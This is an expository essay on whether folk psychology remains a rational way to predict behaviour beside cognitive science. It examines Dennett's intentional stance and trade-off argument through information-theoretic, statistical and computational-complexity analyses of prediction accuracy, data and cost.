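# Folk psychology and cognitive science as ways of predicting behaviour: accuracy, data and cost

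## Two ways of predicting what people do

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of predicting and explaining what people do, mainly by what they believe and want. A driver uses it when he slows down because he can see that a pedestrian at the kerb hasn't noticed the car, and so does someone who expects a friend to be late because the friend thinks the film starts at nine. Cognitive science and neuroscience study the same behaviour by looking for the brain processes that produce it, and they aim to predict it more precisely than folk psychology can. For about half a century, philosophers have argued about what should happen to folk psychology if those sciences are ever completed. Some expect neuroscience to replace it. Others hold that people would still be right to use it, because it predicts behaviour well from very little information.

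The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, illustrated the second position with a predicting contest between an ordinary human being, the Earthling, and a Martian physicist. The Martian can track every particle in the neighbourhood but has never thought of human beings as believing or wanting anything. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She calls the caller "dear", and her half of the conversation makes it clear that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle of wine.

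The Martian makes the same prediction as the Earthling, but it must compute the car's whole journey. This includes the moment at an intersection five miles away when the car slows and so misses another vehicle, whose path the Martian must also compute over some hundreds of metres. The Earthling knows none of this. Its success looks like magic to the Martian, which cannot see how anyone could know that the person who got out at the shop to buy a bottle would get back into the car.

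Dennett's story illustrates the difference in what the two contestants need, though it is not evidence that people predict well, since he wrote the ending himself. The Earthling needs a few overheard sentences and what any adult in that society knows about bosses, dinners and wine shops. That background knowledge took years to acquire, but the Earthling already has it and uses it for many other predictions.

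The Martian's work lets it predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker dialling to order 500 shares of General Motors, which no Earthling can do. Predictions differ in grain, or level of detail, from coarse ones such as "he will order the shares" to fine ones such as the exact finger movements. Yet Dennett argues that a Martian with only the fine prediction would have missed a real regularity. Many other movements, by many other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

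Dennett admits to a flaw in the story, though it doesn't affect the comparison of how much work each prediction takes. To bet with the Earthling, the Martian must already treat the Earthling as having beliefs and a wish to win, so it is odd that it sees no beliefs or wishes in Mrs Gardner. Dennett replies that beings who observe and communicate cannot avoid seeing themselves as having beliefs and wishes, even if they somehow fail to see others that way.

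### What folk psychology includes

The Earthling's reasoning follows a pattern that people rarely spell out, but which Paul Churchland (1981) stated as a law in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. If a person wants some outcome, believes that a certain action would bring it about, and is able to perform that action, then they will perform it unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another way of getting the same result. Mrs Gardner's caller wants wine on the table, believes that stopping at a shop will put it there, and is able to stop. Belief-desire prediction means working out what someone will do in this way, from the beliefs and desires one ascribes to them.

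Folk psychology covers more than prediction. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, list five abilities that normal adults share. People describe one another as believing and wanting things, explain actions by those beliefs and desires, and predict actions. They also anticipate actions without saying anything, as when a baseball umpire who has just thrown out a star player sees the furious manager coming and retreats. Finally, they readily agree with generalisations about the mind, such as that someone in a bar who wants a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one.

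Stich and Ravenscroft's main point is that philosophers have used the label "folk psychology" for two different things. On the account they call internal, folk psychology is a body of rules or principles that people have in their heads and use, mostly without awareness, whenever they predict what others will do. They compare this to grammar, where speakers may rely on rules that they could not state and might not even understand. On the external account, folk psychology is the set of platitudes about beliefs and desires that almost everyone accepts, or a systematic theory from which those platitudes follow. That theory need not correspond to anything in people's heads.

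Which account is right matters a good deal to anyone who wants to call folk psychology false. If people have only a method for reaching predictions, the method may work well or badly, but it makes no claims and so cannot be false. The question matters much less for accuracy and effort, because whether the car turned up and how much work it took to predict that are the same on either account.

### The three stances

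The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett (1971) introduced it in *Intentional Systems* as one of three strategies. The system need not be a person, and his main example was a machine.

Taking the physical stance means predicting a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of physics. For example, a stone dropped from a height *h* lands after √(2*h*/*g*) seconds if air resistance is negligible, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 20 metres, the fall takes about two seconds.

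Someone taking the design stance predicts what a system will do from what its makers, or evolution, designed it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the outside of it. They don't need to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery, so long as it works. To predict what it will do when full of liquid helium, they have to use physics.

The intentional stance is especially useful for predicting something like a chess computer. An opponent can predict its next move by asking what information it has about the board, assuming its goal is to win, and working out the best move given both. According to Dennett, the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in any other way. The method often leaves several candidate moves, but if only half a dozen of the dozens of legal moves are reasonable, it still removes most of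 the uncertainty.

The easier strategies require more assumptions. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, and also when the machine works as built but its programmers built it to play badly. Dennett regards the choice among the three strategies as practical. A person might treat the same computer as an opponent during a game, as a design when rewriting its program, and as a physical object when the power supply burns out.

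Cognitive science and neuroscience fall between the intentional and the physical stance. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, cognitive scientists want a computational account of how the brain builds and uses representations of the world. Stich and Ravenscroft write that cognitive scientists usually break an ability, such as tying one's shoes, into simpler and simpler abilities until they reach operations that the nervous system carries out directly. This is the design stance, because each part has a function. Neuroscience is closer to the physical stance. A neuroscientist who says that a group of cells detects edges is still describing design, but one who follows the chemistry of a single synapse is close to physics.

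The upper boundary is blurred because plenty of laboratory psychology also deals in beliefs and intentions, although philosophers commonly contrast folk psychology with the mechanical explanations of the laboratory. Hochstein, in *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*, gives the example of the Theory of Planned Behaviour, a model in social psychology that predicts what people will do from their beliefs, intentions, social norms and sense of control over the outcome. He argues that this use of "belief" is scientific because experiment and theory govern it, wherever the word came from. If he is right, the data and computation behind a prediction are a better guide to its place on the scale than its vocabulary.

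### Three positions on belief

Much of the argument about folk psychology has run between three philosophers.

Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour, and that the brain's working parts roughly match the beliefs and desires we talk about every day. He takes these states to be formulae in a "language of thought", and he treats the success of everyday prediction as evidence for them.

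Dennett holds that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are real. On his view, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. The brain need not contain a separate item for each belief, just as a planet has a centre of gravity without containing a separate item for it.

Churchland defends eliminative materialism, the view that folk psychology is a false theory that neuroscience should replace. His reasons are that folk psychology leaves much of mental life unexplained and has improved little since the ancient Greeks.

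Dennett (1991) reports in *Real Patterns* that everyone in the dispute over folk psychology, including Fodor and Churchland at its opposite poles, agrees that people can use it to predict human behaviour very reliably. Churchland himself wrote that the average person explains and predicts others "with a facility and success that is remarkable", though he suspected that selective use and forced interpretation might account for much of the success.

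Churchland's agreement that folk psychology predicts behaviour well is some evidence, since he had the most to gain from denying it, but it is still an impression. Dennett says that the strategy works with people "almost all the time", and Stich and Ravenscroft say that the vast majority of such predictions come true, but none of them gives a count. The examples are also easy. Stich and Ravenscroft mention that almost everyone expects a motorist approaching a red light to stop, but anyone who knows the rules of the road could predict that without considering the motorist's beliefs.

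### The trade-off argument

Even if the agreement is well founded, it doesn't follow that people should keep using folk psychology once something more accurate comes along. Dennett thinks they should because folk psychology takes less data and computation to reach a prediction. If someone throws a brick at you, it is easy to predict that you will duck. Dennett thinks it is intractable, and always will be, to make the same prediction by tracing photons from the brick to the eye, and then neurotransmitters from the optic nerve to the motor nerves.

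Dennett adds that a sensible predictor cares about more than accuracy. Someone who bets by a crude rule, and allows for its errors when choosing the odds, may earn as much as a rival with a far more exact rule, because the crude rule leaves time for more bets. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett applies the point to Churchland. He concedes that a description of the brain at the level of its cells would no doubt predict much that folk psychology misses, but says it could be so cumbersome that hardly anyone would want to use it.

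These remarks lie scattered through Dennett's papers. In order, they make up the trade-off argument:

1. Folk psychology predicts well at the grain people ordinarily ask for.
2. It is cheap: it needs few data and little computation.
3. Finer methods make fewer errors or answer finer questions, but they cost far more.
4. For most purposes the gain is not worth the price.
5. So it remains rational to use folk psychology for most purposes, even beside a finished neuroscience.

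The words about grain in the first premise matter. Dennett admits that the intentional stance cannot predict a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech, but it can support a confident bet that the trader will not buy utilities today. He even counts this coarseness as a strength, because it lets people chain one prediction to the next. He imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nobody has seen this happen, yet anyone can predict that the president will confer with the cabinet, the secretary will be suspended during investigations, reporters will cover the story and readers will write to the editor. No physicist could calculate that sequence. But a critic may fairly ask whether people want coarse predictions because they are useful, or because people have never been able to get finer ones.

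The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. It depends on how much harm mistakes do, and Dennett lists the danger of errors among the factors that should determine how much effort to put into a prediction. It also depends on the resources that the more detailed methods need, which can change. Dennett allows that someone might yet find a general-purpose way of predicting people that works better than the intentional stance, though he seems to doubt it.

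The conclusion is about using folk psychology, not about whether it is true. Using Newton's equations does not commit engineers to believing that Newton was right, and someone could accept all five lines and still agree with Churchland that there are no beliefs. Dennett summarises Churchland as expecting people to drop folk psychology everywhere except, perhaps, in daily life. On that reading, the two men disagree more about what to put in textbooks than about what to do in daily life.

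Dennett also holds that the predictive success of folk psychology does not depend on its describing the mechanism, meaning the inner parts and processes that produce behaviour in the person being predicted. This thesis is separate from the trade-off argument, though the two are easily confused. It does not concern any rules that the predictor may have in the head, as on Stich and Ravenscroft's internal account. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) defends the closely related claim that folk psychology places no substantive constraints on how the mind's machinery is built, but Fodor disagrees.

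The trade-off argument could be sound even if the thesis is false, and the thesis could be true even if the argument fails. If the thesis is true, no discovery about the brain's wiring could by itself discredit everyday prediction, but everyday prediction might still prove inaccurate, or a cheap scanner might predict better. If the thesis is false, everyday prediction could still give useful results for little effort in familiar conditions, though there would be more reason to doubt it in unfamiliar ones. The argument's premises also need different kinds of evidence, from records of how often people guess right to the price of a brain scan, so they should be tested one at a time. First, though, "error" and "cost" need more exact definitions than a story about a Martian can provide.

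## What is traded: error, detail, data and computation

A method's error rate is the share of its predictions that are wrong. This number means little unless we specify what the method has to predict, because some things are much easier to predict than others.

### Why coarse predictions come true more often

It is easier to predict that Dennett's stock trader will not buy utilities today than to predict the trader's exact orders, because many outcomes would make the first prediction true and only one sequence of orders would make the second true. The first would be true if, for example, the trader bought shares in a carmaker, sold shares in a bank or made no trades.

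One prediction is coarser than another if it is true whenever the other is true, but can also be true when the other is false. For example, if a list of the day's orders is correct and contains no utilities, the prediction "no utilities today" is also correct. The coarse prediction is therefore at least as probable as the fine one. If the trader buys utilities on one day in twenty, a person who has never heard of the trader can say "no utilities" every morning and be right 95% of the time. A model that named the exact orders on 30% of days would have a much lower score but be a far more impressive predictor.

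In chess, the same knowledge can give very different accuracies depending on how specific the prediction is. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves, which leaves four in a position with 40. If those four are equally likely, a bet on one of them wins 25% of the time, while a bet that the move will be among the four almost always wins. Choosing moves at random would win those bets 2.5% and 10% of the time, so the predictor does about ten times better than chance on both.

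A fair comparison tests both methods on the same question and reports how well blind guessing would do on it. A method that makes detailed predictions can be tested on a less detailed question if someone supplies a translation. The Martian's forecast of the stockbroker's finger movements can be used to predict whether he will order the shares, but only by someone who knows which movements amount to an order. The reverse translation is impossible because "he will order the shares" doesn't specify which finger movements he will make.

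The right level of detail depends on what the predictor needs. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who contrasts an insect-eating bird, which tracks individual insects, with an anteater, which averages over an area full of ants.

### What it costs to describe the noise

Every pattern leaves something unpredicted, and Dennett uses printed dots to make that remainder measurable. Each of his frames has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. His pattern, which he calls "bar code", alternates ten black dots with ten white ones in every row, starting with black, to form five black bars. He printed it six times with different amounts of random noise, which gives some dots the wrong colour for the pattern. In two of the frames a quarter of the dots deviate. Another is almost perfect, and in the last the bars have disappeared.

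The crudest way to send a frame is to give the colour of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. This list, called a bit map, works for any frame. Dennett takes his test for a pattern from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A series has a pattern if some description of it is shorter than the series itself; otherwise it is random. A shorter description of the nearly perfect frame is easy to find, such as "bar code, except for dots 57, 88" followed by a few more dot numbers.

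The exceptions still have to be paid for. It takes just under 10 bits to pick out one dot among 900, so nine exceptions cost about 88 bits. With a quarter of the dots deviating, a plain list of 225 positions would take about 2,200 bits, which is much worse than the bit map. A better code exploits the fact that sender and receiver both know how common exceptions are. It spends few bits on what usually happens and more on what rarely does. If each dot deviates with probability *p*, independently of the others, the lowest average cost per dot is the binary entropy:

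H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At 1% noise, a deviating dot takes 6.6 bits to encode and an ordinary one about 0.015 bits. The average is 0.081 bits per dot, or 73 bits for the frame.

| Dots that deviate | Expected number | Bits to specify them, 900 × H(*p*) | Saving on the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 5% | 45 | 258 | 642 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| One third | 300 | 826 | 74 |
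| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The sender must also describe the bars, which adds a small fixed number of bits. At 50% noise the pattern has gone, and this addition makes the description slightly longer than the bit map. A pattern can still be very useful for prediction when it does little to shorten an exact description. At 25% noise, bar code saves only 19% of the bits, but someone who uses it to bet on the next dot still wins three times out of four.

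Most people who use a pattern don't want an exact copy. Dennett distinguishes someone who wants every exception listed from someone who only wants to know that the frame is bar code with 25% noise. For the second person, two frames with different exceptions show the same pattern, and the 730 bits are unnecessary. A third person may ignore the noise altogether. Everyday prediction usually doesn't need the exceptions either. Someone who expects a friend to be late, for example, doesn't need a list of the times the friend was early.

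A more complicated pattern can predict some of what a simpler one treats as noise. Dennett imagines two observers of the same series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and is wrong only 5% of the time. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, sets out the standard way to compare such patterns, which is to add the bits needed to state the pattern to the bits needed to correct its errors. If Jones is wrong one time in three, Brown saves nearly 570 bits on corrections over 900 dots. His total description is shorter if stating his pattern takes fewer than that many bits more than stating Jones's. Over 90 dots he would save only 57 bits, so the same pattern might not be worth stating. A more complicated pattern is therefore easier to justify when there are more data to describe.

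*Computational Mechanics*, a paper on the mathematics of pattern and prediction, says Dennett was the first, as far as its authors knew, to base an account of what patterns are on predictors that tolerate error. Other work in the field quantified the trade-off between error and complexity. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) measures a model's complexity by how many bits of information it keeps about the past, then looks for the model that predicts the future best with each number of bits. The results form a curve. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) explains that the smaller models on this curve necessarily predict less well than the larger ones, but each is the best for its size.

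According to *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems* (2014), the method also works when the target is a coarse description of the future. An analyst could in principle draw one curve for the trader's exact orders and another for whether the trader buys utilities. The analyst would still have to choose a point on either curve, based on how serious mistakes would be and how much work each model takes to use.

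### The Game of Life and the cost of computing

A short description can take an enormous amount of computation to use. The mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life is an example. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Each cell's state at the next time step depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise, it will be off.

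Three cells in a horizontal row are on, and all the cells around them are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on and stays on. The cells at the ends have one each and go off, while the cells just above and below the middle have three each and come on. The row becomes a column, then a row again at the next tick.

Applying the rule to every cell predicts the grid perfectly, because there is no noise and nothing is hidden. A quicker way is to learn the shapes. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who recognises a glider can tell that in 400 ticks it will be 100 cells further on, without updating any cells. But debris may hit the glider on the way and make this prediction wrong, whereas the full calculation would include the collision. In Dennett's terms, the predictor has moved from the physical stance to the design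 stance.

Mathematicians have proved that gliders and other shapes on the grid can be combined into a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10 trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres wide.

Such a computer could play chess against itself, and Dennett compares two ways of predicting its next move. The first is to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. If "a few" means three, that is about 9 × 10¹⁷ updates, which would take a machine doing a trillion updates a second more than ten days. The second is to work out which chess position the cells represent and look for a good move, as a chess player would.

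The chess player's advantage is mainly in computation and data. The chess player skips the updates and needs only the position on the board, while the other method needs the state of every cell. The law of the grid is already very short and its predictions contain no errors, so the advantage can't come from a shorter or more accurate law. The chess player's knowledge is also portable, as it would apply equally well to a chess program on a laptop. Dennett writes that predictions from physics beat those from design, which beat those from beliefs and desires, but that the winning method is less portable and needs more computation.

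In some ways, the comparison makes the chess player's method look better than it is. The full calculation gives the exact move, including any blunder, while the chess player gets only a likely one. A weak player may be unable to find a strong program's best move. Someone must also first work out which streams of gliders stand for which moves. This need for interpretation matters to the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who, according to Geometry Matters, argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less likely the pattern is to be real. Even if one rejects this test of what is real, the effort of interpretation should be included in the comparison, though a predictor can reuse the interpretation over many games.

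The physical method takes less work in the Game of Life than it would for people. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) notes that Life is simple at the underlying level, whereas beliefs and desires are notoriously complex there. Every cell on the grid is visible, and one rule governs them all. Nobody can observe the state of every neuron in a person, so a physical prediction of what someone will do would require a huge amount of measurement before the computing could begin.

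### When a lower error rate is worth paying for

Betting puts accuracy and effort on the same scale. Suppose Jones and Brown each stake one unit per bet, at even odds, on what comes next. A bettor with error rate *e* wins one unit with probability 1 − *e* and loses one with probability *e*, so the average gain per bet is 1 − 2*e*. Jones, who is wrong one time in three, gains an average of 0.33 units per bet. Brown, who is wrong 5% of the time, gains 0.90. Jones earns more in total if he can place more than 2.7 bets in the time Brown takes to place one.

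For this to work, Jones needs a steady supply of bets and someone willing to offer even odds on all of them. A person deciding whether to lend a friend a large sum makes that choice only once, so speed doesn't help. Good average earnings may also matter little in a single grave case, such as Dennett's example in which the two men disagree about whether a woman called Ella will kill herself.

A general rule follows from adding up what each method costs. Let the coarse method have error rate *e*₁ and cost *c*₁ per prediction, and the finer one *e*₂ and *c*₂. If each error does harm *L*, the methods cost *e*₁*L* + *c*₁ and *e*₂*L* + *c*₂ on average. The finer method is cheaper overall when

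(*e*₁ − *e*₂) × *L* > *c*₂ − *c*₁

A finer method is worth using only if the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the loss per error, exceeds the method's extra cost. Suppose that a finer method cuts the error rate by 0.28, roughly the gap between Jones and Brown, and costs 10 more per prediction. An error must then cost more than about 36 for the method to be worth using. If an error costs 200, the method saves an average of 56 per prediction, but if an error costs 20, it saves only 5.6, which is less than the extra 10 spent.

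The same rule applies to the bets. Being wrong leaves a bettor two units worse off than being right, so Brown's lower error rate is worth about 0.57 units per bet. He should do the extra calculation only if it costs him less than that, including what he loses by missing bets while he calculates.

The predictor pays for equipment and training only once, so their cost per prediction falls as the number of predictions rises. A fixed cost of 10,000 adds 100 to each prediction if there are 100, but only 0.01 if there are a million. A method that is far too expensive for one household may therefore suit an insurance company. Errors also differ in cost. If a missed danger costs 500 and a false alarm costs 5, the predictor must count the two separately, because a method that makes fewer errors overall could still miss more dangers.

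The rule is for comparing two answers to the same question. When the finer method answers a more detailed question, its benefit is the value of the extra detail to the user. An investor has no use for a prediction of how a broker's fingers will move, but a surgeon planning to operate on the broker's hand might need one.

People rarely calculate these trade-offs before deciding how hard to think about someone. Dennett says that evolution and culture have mostly made the choice already, by shaping the senses and habits of thought that people inherit. This saves people the effort of choosing, but what they inherit reflects how much harm errors did and how much effort thinking took in the past, when no finer method was available.

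### How a coarse model can win when data are few

So far the finer method has always made fewer errors, but with limited data it may make more. A predictor needs data both to learn how a kind of system behaves and to find out about the particular case. The Earthling took years to acquire the first kind of data and a few seconds to acquire the second. A scientist who builds a statistical model must collect the first kind deliberately, and having too little of it causes a problem called overfitting.

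A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its sample that don't hold more generally. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) give the example of an equation that predicts a trait from 20 weak predictors, fitted to data on 50 people. The equation appears to account for 45% of the variation between people in that sample. The real relationship in the population accounts for 7%, and the fitted equation accounts for only 2% when the researcher applies it to new people. Overfitting almost disappears with 200 people and five strong predictors, where the corresponding figures are 32%, 31% and 30%.

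Statisticians explain this by splitting a model's expected squared error into two parts. Bias is how far its predictions are from the truth on average, over all the samples that a researcher might have drawn. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Leaving aside noise that no model could predict,

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Yarkoni and Westfall give the extreme example of a model that assigns every person an extraversion score of 15. The model doesn't use the data, so it has no variance and all its error is bias.

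Suppose a coarse model has a bias of 2 and, with the data available, a variance of 1. Its expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A finer model has no bias but a variance of 9, so its error is 9 and the coarse model is more accurate. Variance typically falls in inverse proportion to sample size, but more data doesn't reduce bias, which is error in a consistent direction. With twice the data, both models have an error of 4.5. With ten times the data, the finer model's error falls to 0.9, while the coarse model's is still 4.1, nearly all of it from bias.

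A coarse model known to be false can still predict better than a more flexible one. Yarkoni and Westfall simulated data from a curve with a single bend and fitted two models: a straight line, which cannot match the curve, and a far more flexible formula that includes the true curve as a special case. With a very small sample, the flexible formula fitted the noise and predicted new data badly, but with a large sample it predicted new data better than the line.

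The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to allow for overfitting without collecting new data. A model's log-likelihood measures how well it fits the data it has seen, with higher values meaning a better fit. Akaike showed that this score is too optimistic as a guide to new data, by about one unit for each parameter that the researcher adjusts to fit the sample:

estimated predictive score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

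Suppose a coarse model with 2 parameters has a log-likelihood of −104, and a finer one with 12 parameters has −97. The finer model fits better by 7, but after subtracting 1 for each parameter the scores are −106 and −109, so the coarse model will probably predict better. Ten worthless parameters would improve the fit by about 5 on average by chance, so perhaps 2 of the 7 units reflect something real. With ten times the data, the real part would grow to about 20 and the chance part would stay at about 5. The finer model would then fit better by about 25, which is more than the 10-unit penalty for its extra parameters.

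In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to explain why scientists are often right to prefer simpler theories. They argued that simplicity matters because it helps a theory predict, so scientists need not assume that the world itself is simple. Akaike's correction is reliable only when the sample is large compared with the number of parameters and the new data come from the same source as the old. It does not account for the added error when someone learns how people behave in one setting and then makes predictions about another.

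Parameter count is also a poor guide to how well very large models predict. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, describes "double descent", which can occur in neural networks. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the classical account predicts. Once the model has more parameters than data points, the error can fall again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Del Giudice adds that simple models often do about as well as these large ones in fields with well-defined and meaningful variables. Finding out which kind of model predicts better therefore requires testing both on new cases.

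Dennett's Martian cannot overfit, because it knows the laws of physics and the state of every particle and so has nothing to estimate from a sample. Human scientists do have to estimate from samples, and a model of the mind with dozens of adjustable parameters may need more data and computation than folk psychology and still predict worse. This supports folk psychology more strongly than the trade-off argument does, since the third premise of that argument is that the finer method gives extra accuracy or detail. But a shortage of data favours a coarse method only if that method's bias is small. Someone who predicts a stranger's behaviour from a few remarks relies almost entirely on assumptions learned from other people, which may not fit the stranger.

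## How everyday predictions are made and what they cost

The second premise of the trade-off argument is that folk psychology needs few data and little computation. A quick answer may still take a lot of computing, so this premise is less obvious than it looks in Dennett's story, where the Earthling overhears a few sentences and has an answer at once. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares understanding other people to seeing, which also feels effortless although the brain does elaborate work to produce it. How much computation an everyday prediction takes therefore depends on how people reach it.

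### From exposure to action

Dennett gives a rule for each step of belief-desire prediction. The predictor first assumes that a person believes every truth that matters to the person's interests and that their experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, he knows that it is loaded, and few people would believe him if he said he didn't. He probably doesn't know what share of the people in the room wore glasses, because he had no reason to count them, even though he could have.

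This rule ascribes slightly too many beliefs, since people forget things, and it leaves out false ones. According to Dennett, attributing a false belief requires an explanation of how it arose, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. Suppose a friend looks up a film's start time, and the cinema then moves the film from nine o'clock to half past eight. The friend correctly believes that the website said nine and is usually right, and so wrongly believes that the film starts at nine. Dennett guesses that the rule covers more than nine-tenths of a person's beliefs, though he doubts that anyone could count them.

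The rule for desires is similar. People want survival, food, comfort, entertainment and freedom from pain, and they want whatever they think will get them these things. More unusual desires need a special explanation, or the person's own word that they have them. Nobody could work out by watching a diner that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but he can say so in one sentence, which replaces a great deal of observation.

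Finally, the predictor works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality, then revises downward to allow for the person's limitations. The friend wants to see the whole film, would rather not wait in the foyer, and thinks it starts at nine. So the predictor expects the friend to arrive just before nine and miss nearly half an hour.

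The only facts about the friend that this prediction used were where and when they looked up the time. The rest came from assumptions that fit almost anyone. Belief-desire prediction needs little data about the individual because the predictor has to find out only the exceptions to these assumptions.

### The formal version

Cognitive scientists have turned this procedure into equations that give probabilities. In the usual version, the probability that a person chooses an act rises with exp(β × utility). For an act *a*,

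P(*a*) = exp(β × *U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × *U*(*b*))

where the sum runs over every act *b* that the person could choose, including *a*. The utility *U*(*a*) measures how well the act serves the person's desires, given their beliefs. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better act.

Suppose the friend can take the bus, with a utility of 3, or walk, with a utility of 1. If β is 1, the probability of taking the bus is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88. Only the difference of 2 matters, so utilities of 13 and 11 would give the same probability. If β is 0, the friend chooses at random and the probability is 0.5. If β is 3, it is 0.998. With β at 1, adding a bicycle ride with the same utility as walking lowers the probability of the bus from 0.88 to 0.79, so a predictor who overlooks an option will be too confident.

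The formula works forwards, from desires to acts, but predictors often have to work out the desires first. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning. It applies Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | acts) ∝ P(acts | goal) × P(goal)

A visitor in an office building is equally likely to be heading for the café or the exit. At the first junction she turns left, which someone going to the café would do with probability 0.88 and someone going to the exit with probability 0.12. The probability that she is going to the café is now 0.88. If the same odds apply at later junctions, averaging over the two goals gives the probability of another left turn as 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79. After two left turns, the probability of a third is 0.87. More observation cannot raise this above 0.88, because even someone going to the café sometimes turns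 the wrong way.

To see whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes a wall had a gap. When the dot went round the wall, the volunteers gave lower ratings to a goal it could have reached faster through the gap. Predictions from a version of inverse planning in which goals could change along the way had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings. In another experiment, 23 volunteers predicted which of two routes an agent would take from a new starting point. Predictions from a version that allowed for a stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their answers.

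These figures measure how closely the equations match observers' judgements. The experimenters drew the paths themselves and told the volunteers that the dots were aliens, so there was no real agent whose next move could be used to check the judgements. Baker and colleagues also chose the values of β that best fitted the ratings, so β describes how reliable the observers took the aliens to be. The experiments are good evidence about how people predict, but they don't measure how often people are right.

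Baker and colleagues also tested a rule that takes much less computation, which is to assume that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards. In the first experiment this rule did almost as well as inverse planning, with a correlation of 0.96. When volunteers looked back over a finished path and judged what the agent had wanted earlier, the correlation was 0.91 for the rule and 0.95 for inverse planning. A single step is usually enough to tell what someone wants when they are walking straight towards it. The rule failed only in the experiment with new starting points, where its correlation was 0.54.

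People may also do less than full inverse planning when a task is hard. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) reports that full inverse planning matched people's judgements less well as tasks grew more complex. The match did not worsen when the model included a bias concerning how predictable a plan is.

### Why the general problem is hard

The examples so far have had two or three possible goals and no surprises. Morton (1996), in *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device*, describes a woman who wants to leave a building and thinks the front door is the only way out. She will presumably use the front door, unless she believes that opening it will set off a bomb, or mistakes the skylight for the front door, or panics and runs the other way. The list of exceptions is endless because of what philosophers call holism, meaning that any belief can bear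 on any act if the person's other beliefs connect them.

There are also many possible acts to consider. In *Folk Psychology*, a later survey, Morton imagines someone who wants a small coffee and has the coins for a machine that sells only large ones. She could buy a large one and drink half, perhaps selling the rest, or wait for somebody else to buy a cup and offer to buy half of it. Each option would be rational, and an observer who tried to follow every such line of reasoning would never finish.

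In 2013 Mark Blokpoel, Johan Kwisthout, Iris van Rooij and colleagues proved that inferring goals by inverse planning is computationally intractable in the general case, which is a mathematical counterpart of this worry. As *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) explains, the problem is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, as in the last column of this table, which assumes 100,000 steps a second.

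| Size of the problem, *n* | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

A computer that ran a thousand times faster could handle a problem only about ten units larger in the same time.

The proof applies to the problem in general, but some kinds of case are easy. Blokpoel and colleagues looked for quantities that make the problem tractable when they are small. The problem stays intractable when there are few acts to interpret and few options at each step, even if the person also pursues only a few goals at once or there are only a few candidates for what each goal might be, but not both. It becomes tractable if the person has few goals at once and each has few candidates, or if each goal has few candidates and one overall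 interpretation is much more probable than the rest.

To predict what a friend on the way to the cinema will do, an observer needs to identify only one goal, and there are perhaps five possibilities to check. If a politician has 20 goals at once and there are five possibilities for each, the observer has to consider 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion.

Both restrictions that work require few candidates for each goal, and it isn't clear what would keep the number down. Zeppi and Blokpoel considered whether culture could, since teaching, imitation and shared norms make people more alike. They found that culture could plausibly supply several of the other restrictions but not this one, because everyone in a society might share the same list of possible goals and that list could still be very long.

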